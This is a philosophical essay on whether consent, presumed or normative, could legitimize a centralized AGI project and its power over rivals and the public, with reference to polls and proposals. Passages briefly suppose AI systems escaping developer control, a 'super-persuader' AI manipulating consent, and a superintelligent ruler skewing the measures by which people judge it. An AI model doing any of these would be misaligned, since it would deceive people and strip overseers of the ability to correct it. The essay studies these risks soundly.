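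Hypothetical acceptance helps answer only the question of justification. It shows how good an arrangement looks from a fair point of view, but not what has happened between the project and the farmer. Simmons complains that theories like Rawls's draw on the appeal of voluntary choice without giving much weight to whether people choose. Rawls says that a just society comes as close as a society can to being voluntary. Simmons replies that if Rawls meant this, he would want governments to offer several kinds of citizenship and help dissatisfied people emigrate. An AGI project could likewise respect people's choices by letting communities refuse its services and its government, even though they could not escape its risks.

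Popularity would not make a project legitimate either. Simmons points out that if legitimacy consisted in people's loyalty, a state could gain it by indoctrinating them. A project that controlled the most capable AI systems might be very good at persuading people to approve of it.

The strongest reply to this objection draws on Kant, who held that people without a state may force one another to enter one. He thought that rights are secure only under a common system of law, so someone who stays outside it endangers his neighbours simply by living near them. If so, a morally necessary institution does not need anyone's consent. A defender of centralized development could argue that a single AGI project is necessary in the same way.

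Simmons has two replies. First, a person who stays outside a secure society but respects its members' rights is only a minor threat to them, probably smaller than criminals within the society or hostile foreign states. Second, even if everyone must join some state, Kant does not explain why a person must obey the particular state that claims authority over her. The first reply has little force against a centralized project, since a laboratory training a dangerous system is not a minor threat. The second is more troublesome, because if an American and a Chinese project both claimed to be necessary, an Indian laboratory could not use Kant's argument to determine which of them to obey.

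### What a centralized project needs

A project that began by stopping a few competitors and ended by governing the world would need different moral permissions at different stages. In *The Idea of a Legitimate State* (1999), David Copp treats a state's legitimacy as a bundle of separate rights, which suggests that a project could have some of these rights and lack others. The same questions arise whether a government, a company or a coalition runs the project, since philosophers now ask about the legitimacy of many institutions besides states, as Adams observes in *Institutional Legitimacy*.

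At a minimum, the project needs permission to expose people to its risks, and hypothetical acceptance is most useful here. People expose one another to small risks all the time, as when they drive, and a rule requiring everyone's consent would forbid almost everything. Drivers claim no authority over pedestrians, only that pedestrians could reasonably be expected to accept the risk, given what everyone gains from roads. If the project's risks passed Scanlon's test, they would be permissible, and if people would accept them behind a veil of ignorance, that would at least be evidence that they were fair.

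However, a project with a 10% chance of killing everyone is very different from a road. Most people are sometimes drivers and sometimes pedestrians, but the project's leaders would impose its risks on everyone and keep control for themselves.

This kind of permission can also expire. Suppose people would accept the project at a 10% risk, but the first tests of its system show that the risk is 30%. The organisers could not rely on what people would have accepted before the tests, just as the buyer could not rely on what the painting's owner would have accepted on Monday. The organisers would have to ask again whether people would accept the project, this time at a 30% risk.

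The project also needs a right to stop its rivals by force. Simmons allows a state to protect its willing members and to resist people who actively try to undermine it, but not to force unwilling people to take part, even if it cannot survive without them. A company that refuses to sell chips to the project is declining to take part, and the project's need for chips gives it no right to seize them. A rival that trains a system likely to escape human control is endangering other people, who may stop it for the same reason they may stop a drunk driver, whether or not the driver would have agreed to this behind a veil of ignorance.

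The justification therefore comes from the danger, and hypothetical acceptance adds little. But a right based on danger is narrower than the one the organisers want. It permits force only against rivals who are really dangerous, and only as much as it takes to stop them. It also belongs to anyone who can use it properly. If the project has a 10% chance of causing extinction, its rivals could appeal to the same right and try to stop the project.

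To avoid this, the organisers need an exclusive right to develop AGI. Hypothetical acceptance might show that some single body should have that right, but not that it should be theirs. Similarly, even if a town would accept having only one fire brigade, that would not give the first group of volunteers a right to disband the others. Something has to give a particular body the right, such as a treaty, an election or an appointment by an institution that already has authority. All of these involve somebody's actual consent, though usually not everybody's.

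Finally, the organisers want other people to have a duty to comply. Part of this duty exists already, because developers must not expose everyone to a grave risk of death, whether or not a project orders them to stop. The project's orders would matter most where this existing duty is vague. Suppose the project bans training runs above a certain size, and a laboratory has good evidence that its slightly larger run is safe. The laboratory has a duty to stop only if the project has the authority to set the limit.

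Hypothetical consent cannot create that authority directly, for the same reason that it cannot create a debt to the uninvited gardener. Rawls argues indirectly, in a way Stark uses to complete her account, that everyone has a natural duty to support and obey "just institutions that exist and apply to us". The parties behind the veil would choose this duty, but it is a moral principle like the duty not to harm people, so it does not need anyone's actual consent. If the project were just, the laboratory would have to observe the project's limit.

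The duty to support just institutions that "apply to us" is hard to extend to a centralized AI project. A person born in a country finds its institutions already there, but a centralized project would be new, and it would come to apply to most people because its organisers declared that it did. Simmons argues that a general duty to support just institutions cannot tie a person to any particular one, since she would owe the same support to every just institution in the world. This objection would be weaker if only one AGI project existed, because there would be no other project to support. But that project would have become the only one by stopping the rest, so its organisers could not cite the duty to justify having stopped them.

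Simmons accepts that a justified institution gives people moral reasons not to undermine it, and usually some reason to support it. Those reasons and the duty not to endanger others may be enough to oblige a laboratory not to train in secret, but they don't require ordinary people to pay the project's taxes, work for it or obey its laws. If the project became a de facto world government, as MacAskill fears, it would make those demands of people who had never dealt with it.

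## When missing consent can be presumed or set aside

An unconscious woman arrives in an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent to give one, but she can't consent. The doctor may go ahead anyway, apparently because she would agree if she were awake. This is the best case for hypothetical consent, and even Dworkin accepted it, although he thought a hypothetical contract binds nobody. A defender of a centralized AI project therefore has good reason to ask whether humanity is in a similar position.

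### Having the decision and living by one's commitments

Enoch then considers a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds. She would benefit from the blood as much as the first patient, and neither has consented. Enoch is unsure whether the doctor may treat her, but he is sure that the two cases differ morally. The obvious explanation is that only the first patient would have consented.

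He also uses the first patient to answer the objection that hypothetical consent is redundant because her reasons for agreeing would justify the transfusion by themselves. The doctor does not need to know what those reasons are. She might agree because she fears death, feels a duty to her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper, and the transfusion would be permissible in each case. Her agreement explains why it is permissible in all of these cases, which no single reason does. The reply is weaker if we ask what she would accept if she were rational, because we then have to consider the reasons themselves.

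A third patient is afraid of needles and would refuse the transfusion if he were awake. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat him while he is unconscious. This patient would be glad to lose his fear, whereas the Christian Scientist wants to keep her faith and act on it. Her commitment is central to who she is, and treating her against it would be an attack on her self. The difference doesn't depend on her objection being more rational than his, since we can suppose that a perfectly rational person would have neither the fear nor the faith.

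Enoch concludes that consent protects two kinds of autonomy: nonalienation, which is living by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the last word. In his example of sovereignty, his daughter refuses to pass him the salt at dinner because she is worried about his health. He has no deep commitment to salt, but what he puts on his food is his decision. Telling him that he would decline the salt under better conditions would not answer his objection.

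Hypothetical consent can therefore support nonalienation but not sovereignty. The two usually go together, but Enoch (2020) points out in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* that a government can respect one without the other. If it forces a policy on me that fits my deepest values, the policy does not alienate me, but the government has still taken the decision away from me. An unconscious patient cannot decide, so her sovereignty matters less, and the doctor can focus on what the patient cares about.

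Enoch thinks sovereignty is of the utmost importance in politics. A dictatorship that governed according to everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship, and he calls attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless". He still gives such consent some weight in politics. Suiting everyone's commitments would count in an arrangement's favour, and hypothetical consent can sometimes make an act less wrong without making it permissible. If the leaders of an AGI project used their systems to learn what people value and governed accordingly, their subjects would have one less complaint but still no say in how they were governed.

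### What makes the transfusion permissible

The doctor can rely on a guess about the patient's wishes because of four features of the case:

- Nobody can ask the patient.
- She will die if the doctor waits until somebody can.
- The doctor's guess rests on the patient's own values.
- Nobody knows of any refusal.

If the patient could safely wait an hour and would be awake by then, the doctor would have to wait and ask. A centralized project struggles to meet any of the four conditions.

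Most of the adults whom the project would affect are conscious and able to answer. The difficulty of asking everyone does not justify asking no one, though a defender can say that nobody could organise a vote of eight billion people and that many of them live under governments that would not let them answer freely. The organisers might also create the difficulty themselves, for instance by keeping the project secret from rivals and therefore from the public. A surgeon who had weeks to discuss an operation but waited until the patient was under anaesthetic could not use the patient's inability to answer as an excuse.

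An intelligence explosion might leave only months to act, but scientists and developers are already warning about it in public, so governments have time to consult people beforehand. If an emergency did come without warning, it would justify acting without consent only where the action could not wait. A doctor may give an unconscious patient blood she needs to survive, but may not also straighten her nose because she would probably like it. Similarly, an emergency might justify stopping a dangerous training run while governments consulted their citizens, but it would not justify a permanent monopoly.

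Another of Enoch's examples, based on one of John Stuart Mill's, suggests the same limit. A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and you cannot warn him because you share no language. You may hold him back, although he is plainly trying to cross. Once an interpreter arrives and explains the danger, you can no longer appeal to what he would want if he knew about it, because you can ask him. A laboratory that endangers other people is different, since others may stop it whether or not it consents.

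To guess what a patient would consent to, the doctor can ask her family about her beliefs or look for a card in her wallet. The project's organisers would have to guess for billions of people who disagree. One person believes that humans should never create minds greater than their own, and another hopes that such a mind will cure her son. No single guess could be faithful to both. The defender's best evidence is that almost everyone wants to survive, but this doesn't settle what they would accept in order to survive. The Christian Scientist may want to survive and still refuse treatment. Enoch adds that we might not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments at all.

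**Whether anyone has refused.** The organisers know that many people oppose creating superintelligence, because people have said so in polls and some have signed a public statement.

It also matters that the patient will wake up and can then refuse further treatment, complain or sue. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a theory that treats governments as fiduciaries, meaning agents who must act in other people's interests. Under this theory, people need not have chosen their fiduciary, but they must be able to end the arrangement. A project whose leaders nobody could remove would fail this requirement, as would a doctor who kept his patient sedated to keep deciding for her.

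### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom compares developing AGI to operating on a patient with advanced heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which writers who oppose AGI development sometimes use. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation could kill her at once, but if it succeeds she will have many more years in better health. Whether and when she should have it depends on how she feels about risk, how much she values later years, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

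The comparison with surgery shows that a large risk of death can be worth taking when the alternative is also death, a point Bostrom's life expectancy estimates develop. It is less helpful on consent, because a patient can refuse an operation that would probably lengthen her life, or postpone it for personal reasons. Superintelligence would be a single operation on eight billion people, who could not each refuse or postpone it and would all die if it failed.

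These patients also need different things. Bostrom accepts that the best date for the operation depends on age, health and circumstances, so even a surgeon who understood everyone's interests perfectly could not find a date that suits them all. He adds in a footnote that what people say they want may differ from what is in their interests. They may misjudge the risk or misunderstand their interests, but they may also care about others, as when an old woman wants a slower timetable for her grandson's sake or someone cares about generations not yet born. Only mistakes give the surgeon a reason to discount what his patients say. The grandmother's wish is the kind of commitment that nonalienation protects.

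Bostrom's paper also contains evidence that people are bad at guessing what patients want. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds said they would give up at most a month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The surrogates who made decisions for them systematically underestimated this reluctance. If surrogates misjudged a single patient whose case they knew, the organisers of an AGI project are unlikely to do better with billions of strangers.

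A defender can reply that refusing the operation is also a decision for everyone. If most people vote against superintelligence, a dying man who would gladly have taken the risk loses his only chance. This is true, and it shows that the medical model cannot settle the matter either way. A hospital can give each patient a veto because one patient's refusal does not affect the next patient's operation. Giving every person on Earth a veto would rule out superintelligence permanently, while letting anyone demand it would force the risk on everyone else. People need some way to decide together, and guessing what they would want, as a surgeon might for a patient, is a poor substitute for that.

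The organisers of a centralized project also want to be the only ones developing AI and to decide when it is built. People who would consent to AI being developed might not consent to those terms, just as a patient who wants an operation may still prefer another surgeon or a second opinion.

### What living people say

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. The communications firm Bryson Gillette, which surveyed them in late September 2026, defined this as AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" and gave research, strategy and persuasion as examples. If someone did build it, 61% expected humans to keep little or no control over it. Some of the 58% might accept a government project, since the question they answered was about companies.

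The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, while only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The majority's refusal is conditional, and a defender of centralized development could say that a single project would be the best way to meet the condition, because it could stop and test its systems.

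However, safety might not satisfy everyone who objects. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes a poll in which the firm Blue Rose asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies regard as success. Of the respondents, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist. Teslo interprets these results as a rejection of AI that has gone right. If so, these people would object to a project even if its organisers solved alignment.

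Answers about the pace of AI development depend heavily on the options respondents are given. In the Blue Rose poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options. In that poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Some of the people who would push the button would probably choose a slowdown if the poll offered one.

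An October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found broadly similar results. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% thought the pace was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, notes that eight in ten thought the US government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half thought it highly important to compete with China, a common argument for an American project.

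People are also reluctant to trust those who would probably run a centralized project. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Associated Press poll, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should regulate AI, only 11% chose the president, and about one in ten wanted no regulation. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* discusses a larger Blue Rose poll, which asked 12,000 Americans who should own robots and AI systems if these did almost all paid work, and concludes that Americans want the gains shared broadly and equally.

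Another Quinnipiac question comes close to the choice between a race and a monopoly. In response, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. A single project is supposed to reduce the danger from autonomous agents, but it could increase the danger from humans. The match is imperfect because the human danger includes terrorists as well as tyrants, and a single project might make it harder for terrorists to get powerful AI.

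None of these pollsters asked whether people would accept a single project with its rivals stopped or absorbed. They also interviewed only Americans, who are more likely than most people to benefit from an American project. The polls therefore do not show that humanity has refused a centralized project, but they do show that nobody can presume consent to building superintelligence, at least in the United States, where the leading developers are.

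Some critics would give the polls less weight. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 69% of 6,594 respondents expected superintelligent AI to be harmful and 17% expected it to be beneficial. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, calls this a "science-fiction hypothetical" in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). It also complains that Blue Rose gave less prominence to a more balanced result, in which 44% of the same respondents were optimistic about the future of AI in general and 41% were pessimistic. ITIF is right that the general question better reflects how people feel about AI as a whole. But a centralized project would aim to build superintelligent AI, so the question about superintelligence is more relevant here.

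The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is a more direct refusal. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. According to Rost, more than 133,000 people have signed it, including leading AI researchers.

That is about one person in 60,000, and the signatories chose themselves, so the number is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. But each person who signed has actually refused. A doctor who finds a signed card refusing blood in a patient's wallet cannot ignore it just because few patients carry one. The doctor can respect that refusal and still treat other patients, but the organisers of an AGI project cannot exempt the signatories from its effects. The Statement's condition avoids this problem because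 it requires strong public support without giving any individual a veto.

### How far a defender may improve people before asking them

A defender can object that most respondents know little about AI. Few could explain misalignment, and fewer have compared a race to develop AI with a monopoly on its development. The defender would therefore ask what respondents would say if they understood the question, but the answer depends on how much the defender imagines them changed.

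Suppose people only learn the relevant facts, as the man at the bridge does when the interpreter arrives. They are then still recognisably the same people, but they may well refuse. Leading AI researchers have signed the Statement, and Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought studied the case for a single Western project in detail and tentatively opposed it. More information would change some people's minds, but there is no reason to expect it to change nearly everyone's.

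The defender can make agreement more likely by imagining that people are also perfectly rational, impartial and unaware of their own position. But each of these assumptions removes something that might lead a real person to refuse. If becoming perfectly rational would make the Christian Scientist give up her faith, a doctor can truthfully say that her rational self would accept the blood, but the actual patient has no reason to regard that self as speaking for her. Someone whose religion or philosophy forbids creating superintelligence could make the same objection to a project's organisers.

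To decide how much idealisation is legitimate, Enoch asks why people's actual responses matter in the first place, and whether that reason also supports caring about their idealised responses. We value water because it quenches thirst, for example, which gives us no reason to value imaginary water. By contrast, a philosopher who thinks that being red is a matter of looking red may have good reason to add "to normal observers in good light". If we care about consent because people should live by their own commitments, we may correct for panic or a false belief about a bridge, but we may not replace the commitments themselves.

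Actual consent can be suspect too. Enoch observes that a person who hands her wallet to a robber does not give him a right to it, and that oppressed people sometimes accept their oppression. He argues that preferences are less autonomous when injustice has shaped them. A defender of the project might try to use this argument to discount people's refusal, but would have to show that injustice, not just ignorance, caused it. The argument is easier to use against a project already in power, because its subjects might have learned to want only what its leaders allowed.

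A compromise would be to choose a hundred people at random, give them several months with experts from every side, and ask them to decide. They would be real people with their own values, and they would know far more than a poll respondent. But several months may be too short for a subject this difficult, and the members might simply defer to whichever experts seemed most authoritative. They might also think differently about good policy than about what they want for their own lives. A verdict in favour would be better evidence than a philosopher's prediction. But the other eight billion people would not have taken part, and the assembly could speak for them only if they had authorised it to.

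Even a perfect prediction of what someone would say might not capture her commitments. Enoch imagines a sincere but weak-willed Christian Scientist who would ask for a blood transfusion if he were awake and afraid of dying. A woman might sign the Statement on principle and later, when terminally ill, beg for a superintelligence that could cure her. Her hypothetical consent would then conflict with her deepest values. Enoch does not know how a doctor should treat the weak-willed patient if he is unconscious, and a project's organisers would be no better placed to decide which of the woman's wishes counted.

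### Estlund's normative consent

The political philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that a refusal sometimes has no force because it is wrong to refuse. He calls this "normative consent". It depends on what a person ought to agree to, so nobody has to guess what she would say.

Estlund's main example is a plane crash. A flight attendant who is trying to help the injured tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe would be under her authority if he agreed, but he refuses for no good reason. Estlund finds it hard to believe that Joe can escape her authority just by behaving badly, and concludes that Joe has the same duty to obey as if he had agreed.

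Estlund supports this by comparing refusal with consent. Everyone accepts that consent can be void, as when a person agrees at gunpoint. He sees no reason why refusal, unlike consent, should always count. On his view, a refusal of authority is void when it is morally wrong to refuse.

Joe already had a duty to help injured people, but the attendant's authority also requires him to help in the way she directs. If she tells him to hold a bandage, he may not carry water instead, even if he thinks that would be just as useful. An AGI project would need this kind of authority to stop a laboratory whose training run is over the project's limit but probably safe. Normative consent could give the project that authority if the laboratory would be wrong to refuse consent, but hypothetical consent could not.

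The redundancy charge applies here as well. Whatever makes Joe's refusal wrong, such as the suffering of the injured and the attendant's training, may also give him a duty to obey her without any appeal to consent. Gopal Sreenivasan raised this kind of objection in an exchange with Estlund in 2009. Enoch thinks Estlund's theory is especially vulnerable to it, because we can know that the unconscious patient would agree without knowing why, but we have to look at the reasons to know that Joe ought to agree. Estlund could answer that many different reasons can make a refusal wrong, and that they all have the same effect on authority. Enoch recalls hearing him suggest something like this.

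Another difficulty is that wrongful refusals often do count. A millionaire may be wrong to give nothing to famine relief, but a charity cannot take his money as though he had donated it. If someone ought to promise to visit her mother but doesn't, she breaks no promise by staying at home. A refusal of sex always counts, which Enoch explains by the great importance of sovereignty over one's own body.

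Estlund accepts the point about sex. He applies normative consent only to authority, the power to give people duties, and not to permission to do things to them. This makes his theory more plausible but less useful to a project. If the theory succeeds, a rival laboratory has a duty to stop when the project's organisers tell it to, but they would need a separate argument to show that they may send in the police if it carries on.

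The flight attendant also has advantages that a project's leaders would lack. The airline appointed her, the passengers knew her role when they boarded, and nobody else is claiming to be in charge. Her knowledge of first aid alone would not give her authority. Estlund calls the inference from knowing best to being entitled to rule the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost applies this to a superintelligent system governing people, but it applies equally to human experts. Even if the project's scientists understand alignment better than anyone else, that does not make it wrong for other people to refuse their orders.

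### Whether it would be wrong to refuse an AGI project

Joe does wrong because people nearby are hurt, obeying would burden him little, and he has no better way of helping. With AI, experts disagree about the size of the danger, as shown by the extinction forecasts mentioned earlier. They also disagree about politics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that in July 2026 foreign policy specialists disagreed about almost every aspect of AI's capabilities and governance in 2035, though almost all agreed that governments are failing to keep up.

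Disagreement among experts does not always excuse a refusal. If half the engineers think the plane may explode, a passenger should obey an order to leave it, because leaving takes him a few minutes and staying could block other people's escape. But the more people have to give up to follow an order, the stronger the evidence for it has to be, and a centralized project might involve asking people to give up their political independence for good.

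The invented figures in the veil of ignorance example show how much this depends on the estimates. In that example, a single project raised the risk of lasting tyranny by 10 percentage points. If extinction has a utility of 0, life under tyranny 20 and a good future 100, the project is worth having only if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 8 points. Someone who thinks a race carries a 5% risk of extinction should therefore refuse the project even if it would eliminate that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept the project only if it would remove more than four fifths of the risk. If the risk is 20%, halving it is enough.

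An informed and sincere person could accept any of these estimates, so it is hard to say that people who refuse consent are doing wrong. Estlund's own theory makes this harder still. He holds that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, meaning roughly every view reasonable enough to deserve consideration. A justification that depends on a high estimate of the danger fails this test if some qualified people reasonably believe a lower one.

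A defender might reply that whether a refusal is wrong depends on the facts, not on anyone's opinion. If a race would kill everyone, refusing the only project that could prevent it would be wrong, even if nobody could know this yet. But then the organisers could not know whether they had authority either. A rival government with a different estimate could make the same claim for its own project.

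Refusing a narrower authority would be much harder to defend. Suppose an AI system has escaped from its developer's control, and an inspector with a public mandate orders the company to halt one training run for a month while she finds out why. The company would lose some time and money by complying, but refusing could endanger everyone. People who disagree about the long-term risk could still agree that the inspector should investigate. Like the flight attendant's order, hers is urgent, limited and temporary.

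An authority like the inspector's might not need normative consent, however, because people seem willing to give actual consent. A Quinnipiac poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed.

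## The project people would accept and the project that would be built

The third premise is that the project people would accept is the one that actually gets built. If people would accept a centralized project only on certain terms, their acceptance does not support a project that drops those terms, just as a woman's willingness to lend her car for a weekend does not entitle the borrower to keep it.

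### What people would ask for

Someone behind the veil of ignorance will almost certainly turn out to have no part in running the project and will probably live outside the countries that own it. She would therefore want a share of the benefits, control over her own life, a way to remove the project's leaders, and a date when their power ends. People applying Scanlon's test would ask for much the same terms, because they give anyone the project might endanger or rule less reason to object.

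Bostrom and colleagues argue for sharing the benefits of superintelligence by imagining a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If somebody builds superintelligence, she bears part of the risk, so fairness requires that she also receive part of the gains if things go well. They generalize this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, especially if nobody could compensate them for the harm afterwards, for instance because they would be dead. They add that policymakers should not apply the principle so strictly that it discourages useful experiments.

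If a project has a 10% chance of killing the girl, and nothing else can go wrong, her life must be at least 11% better in the remaining cases than it would have been without AGI, or she loses on balance. After a success, this would be cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output could give everyone an income of $40,000 a year. Sharing is therefore the term a real project is most likely to honour. But compensating the girl would not mean she had given permission, just as a driver who dents a parked car and leaves enough money for the repair still had no right to hit it. A generous income also would not let her remove the people who ruled her.

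MacAskill's terms deal more directly with power. In Forethought's note on world government, he recommends that the project's members agree to renegotiate its governance after a set number of years, because designing a good world government is very hard and people will do it better after more thought and with AI's help. Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would not violate their sovereignty. Without these, they would have more reason to steal the model, neglect safety to catch up, or attack.

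MacAskill would also fix each member's voting share in advance. If votes depended on population, a country could take control after AGI by rapidly creating digital citizens, or by raising children with artificial wombs and robots. Giving every country one vote would avoid this, but it would give each person in about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power as an American. He accepts that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate too.

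The AI safety researcher Nate Soares adds that a group that acts alone must not go on to decide what the future should be like. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), posted under the name So8res, he says he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since none exists, whoever is in a position to prevent a catastrophe may have to act. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent 2,000 years ago. He wants the group to remove the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral progress.

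Soares's condition would rule out a project that made its founders' ideology permanent law. The condition is harder to satisfy than it looks, because a group that stops everyone else from building AGI has already decided a great deal, and someone still has to choose the process that takes over from the group.

### Terms that depend on bargaining power

MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies to a global democracy, partly because the United States would not give up so much power and might build AGI alone if other countries insisted on one. This may well be true, but it explains why nobody would build the fairer project, so it counts against the third premise.

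His other reasons concern the results. He argues that a global democracy would add little moral diversity, because expanding from hundreds of millions of voters to eight billion multiplies the number of people represented by only about ten, whereas replacing one ruler with 100 million voters multiplies it by 100 million. He adds that most beings who matter morally are not yet born and would have no vote either way. He also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join his coalition.

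The survey gives people behind the veil some reason to worry about a global vote, although someone who wants a strong leader at home may not want one for the whole world. They should find the argument about diversity less persuasive. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal have roughly 9% of the world's population, so a person behind the veil has about a 91% chance of living somewhere else. She would want her own say even if the founders already represented many moral outlooks.

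In Forethought's companion note, MacAskill calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but says it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. He says the United States would join because the plan would let it "entrench its dominance in AI". An American president would have much less reason to sign a treaty that people behind a veil of ignorance would write.

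Under the draft treaty, most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone with its 52% of the votes. Major decisions, including amendments to the treaty, would need two thirds, which the other members could not reach without the United States. The draft requires definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner, but the United States could block any new terms it disliked, and the draft has no rule for what happens if members miss the deadline.

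MacAskill's summary of the proposal also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. This would stop the United States from passing them with the support of countries that bought shares later. The draft treaty omits this condition, perhaps by oversight, since MacAskill expects its details to be wrong. But safeguards can be lost just as easily between the proposal that people consider and the document that governments sign.

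### Who decides what other people would accept

Imaginary people cannot correct anyone who misreports their choice. Some real person has to judge what they would accept, and that person would probably be one of the project's organisers.

Locke's social contract is an early example of how such a judgement can go wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke assumed that women, and men without enough property, could rationally agree to give up equal political rights in return for the benefits of political society. He therefore considered a constitution legitimate even though it left power with a small class of propertied men. The people whose agreement he assumed had no chance to correct him. Kant's version of the contract, in which a lawmaker asks whether a whole people could have agreed to a law, has a similar weakness if that lawmaker wants to pass the law.

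A thought experiment that hid the organisers' identity from them would not remove this problem, because they would still have to estimate how dangerous a race is and how bad life would be if their own project kept its power. Few people who seek power expect to become tyrants, so even sincere organisers are likely to underestimate the second danger.

Soares is more optimistic about who would be in charge. He thinks a group able to solve alignment must be unusually competent and sane, and that alignment researchers take it for granted that no nation or faction should own the future. He may be right about his colleagues, but a government could take over their laboratory, and technical skill is weak evidence that someone will give up power.

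The organisers could instead build the project first and ask for people's actual consent later. Bostrom and colleagues explain that this might not help if there were a "super-persuader", an AI system able to talk almost anyone into almost any position or deal. A person's agreement would then no longer show that a deal was acceptable. They suggest counting consent as valid only if the person had a qualified AI adviser of her own. Under a monopoly, however, every capable adviser might come from the project that wanted her consent.

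### Whether anyone could enforce the terms

Suppose the organisers sincerely agree to fair terms before they build AGI. At that stage, other countries can still threaten them with sanctions, war or a rival project. If the project succeeds, those threats lose their force just when the organisers have most to gain from breaking their word.

In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse illustrates this with a deal between the United States and China. Each starts with 10 units of resources and a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each doubling is equally valuable to them, this gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each country 5,000, so both should want to sign. But if one country becomes more than about 92% sure of winning,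 it would rather gamble than share equally, and once it has won, it could take the other 5,000 units as well.

Moorhouse considers several ways to hold such a deal together. The two countries could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations. This would work only if each could observe the other's strength, both cared enough about future cooperation, and no single violation could be decisive. But a centralized project is meant to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up, so a single violation could be decisive. The countries could also sign a shorter deal and renegotiate it later, as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty allowed by providing for a review after 30 years. But the stronger country would dictate the new terms, and both might race to be stronger when the deal expired.

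AI might make stricter enforcement possible. Moorhouse suggests that each country could give an AI system the power to damage its own side if it broke the agreement, or that the countries could jointly build an impartial military controlled by AI. He is more hopeful than not that some combination of methods would work, though leaders may find the most promising ones too strange or untested to trust. Each country would also have to check that the other's enforcement system would do what its owners claimed.

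Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a centralized project develop technology for verifying international agreements, and that a special division plan for emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power. These plans would be useful against a rogue engineer but less so against the project's leaders, who would employ the people responsible for carrying out the plans. Outsiders would be safer with protections that were working before the project became powerful, such as encryption keys held abroad and inspectors whom the leaders could not dismiss.

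### Rulers whom nobody can understand

Enforcing the terms also requires noticing when the leaders break them. Rost argues that theories of legitimate government assume rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds. Citizens can hold an institution accountable only if they can find out what it does, make it justify its decisions and impose consequences when it performs badly.

These checks usually work independently. A central bank may reveal little about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its officials, see whether inflation is on target and replace the people in charge. Rost thinks all the checks would weaken together if a superintelligent AI governed, because they all depend on people being able to judge its performance. If people could not understand its explanations, questioning it would tell them little. They might have to judge it by results, but it could influence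 the measures they used, and they might not know what would have happened without it.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw it. A company may claim trade secrecy to hide how its software assesses criminals, but people could understand the method if it were disclosed. A 200-page legal opinion is hard to read, but a patient reader can follow it. A superintelligent system's reasons might be beyond any human reader, in which case disclosure would not help.

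Rost discusses an AI system that holds public authority, whereas a human board would run MacAskill's project, and human leaders have minds like their subjects'. But the board might rely on a superintelligence for its decisions. If its members understood the system's advice, they could explain it to outsiders, although they might prefer to keep it secret. If they did not understand it, they could not check whether the system was serving the purposes that people had accepted, and Rost's argument would apply to the board as well.

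One objection to Rost is that he takes his standards from democratic theory, so an AI ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability and the use of secret software in criminal sentencing doing badly on legitimacy. He also treats some of the problems as solvable. For example, several AI systems that check one another might prevent a single failure from being catastrophic, though this would be less reliable if one project built them all.

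### Whether an interim project would end

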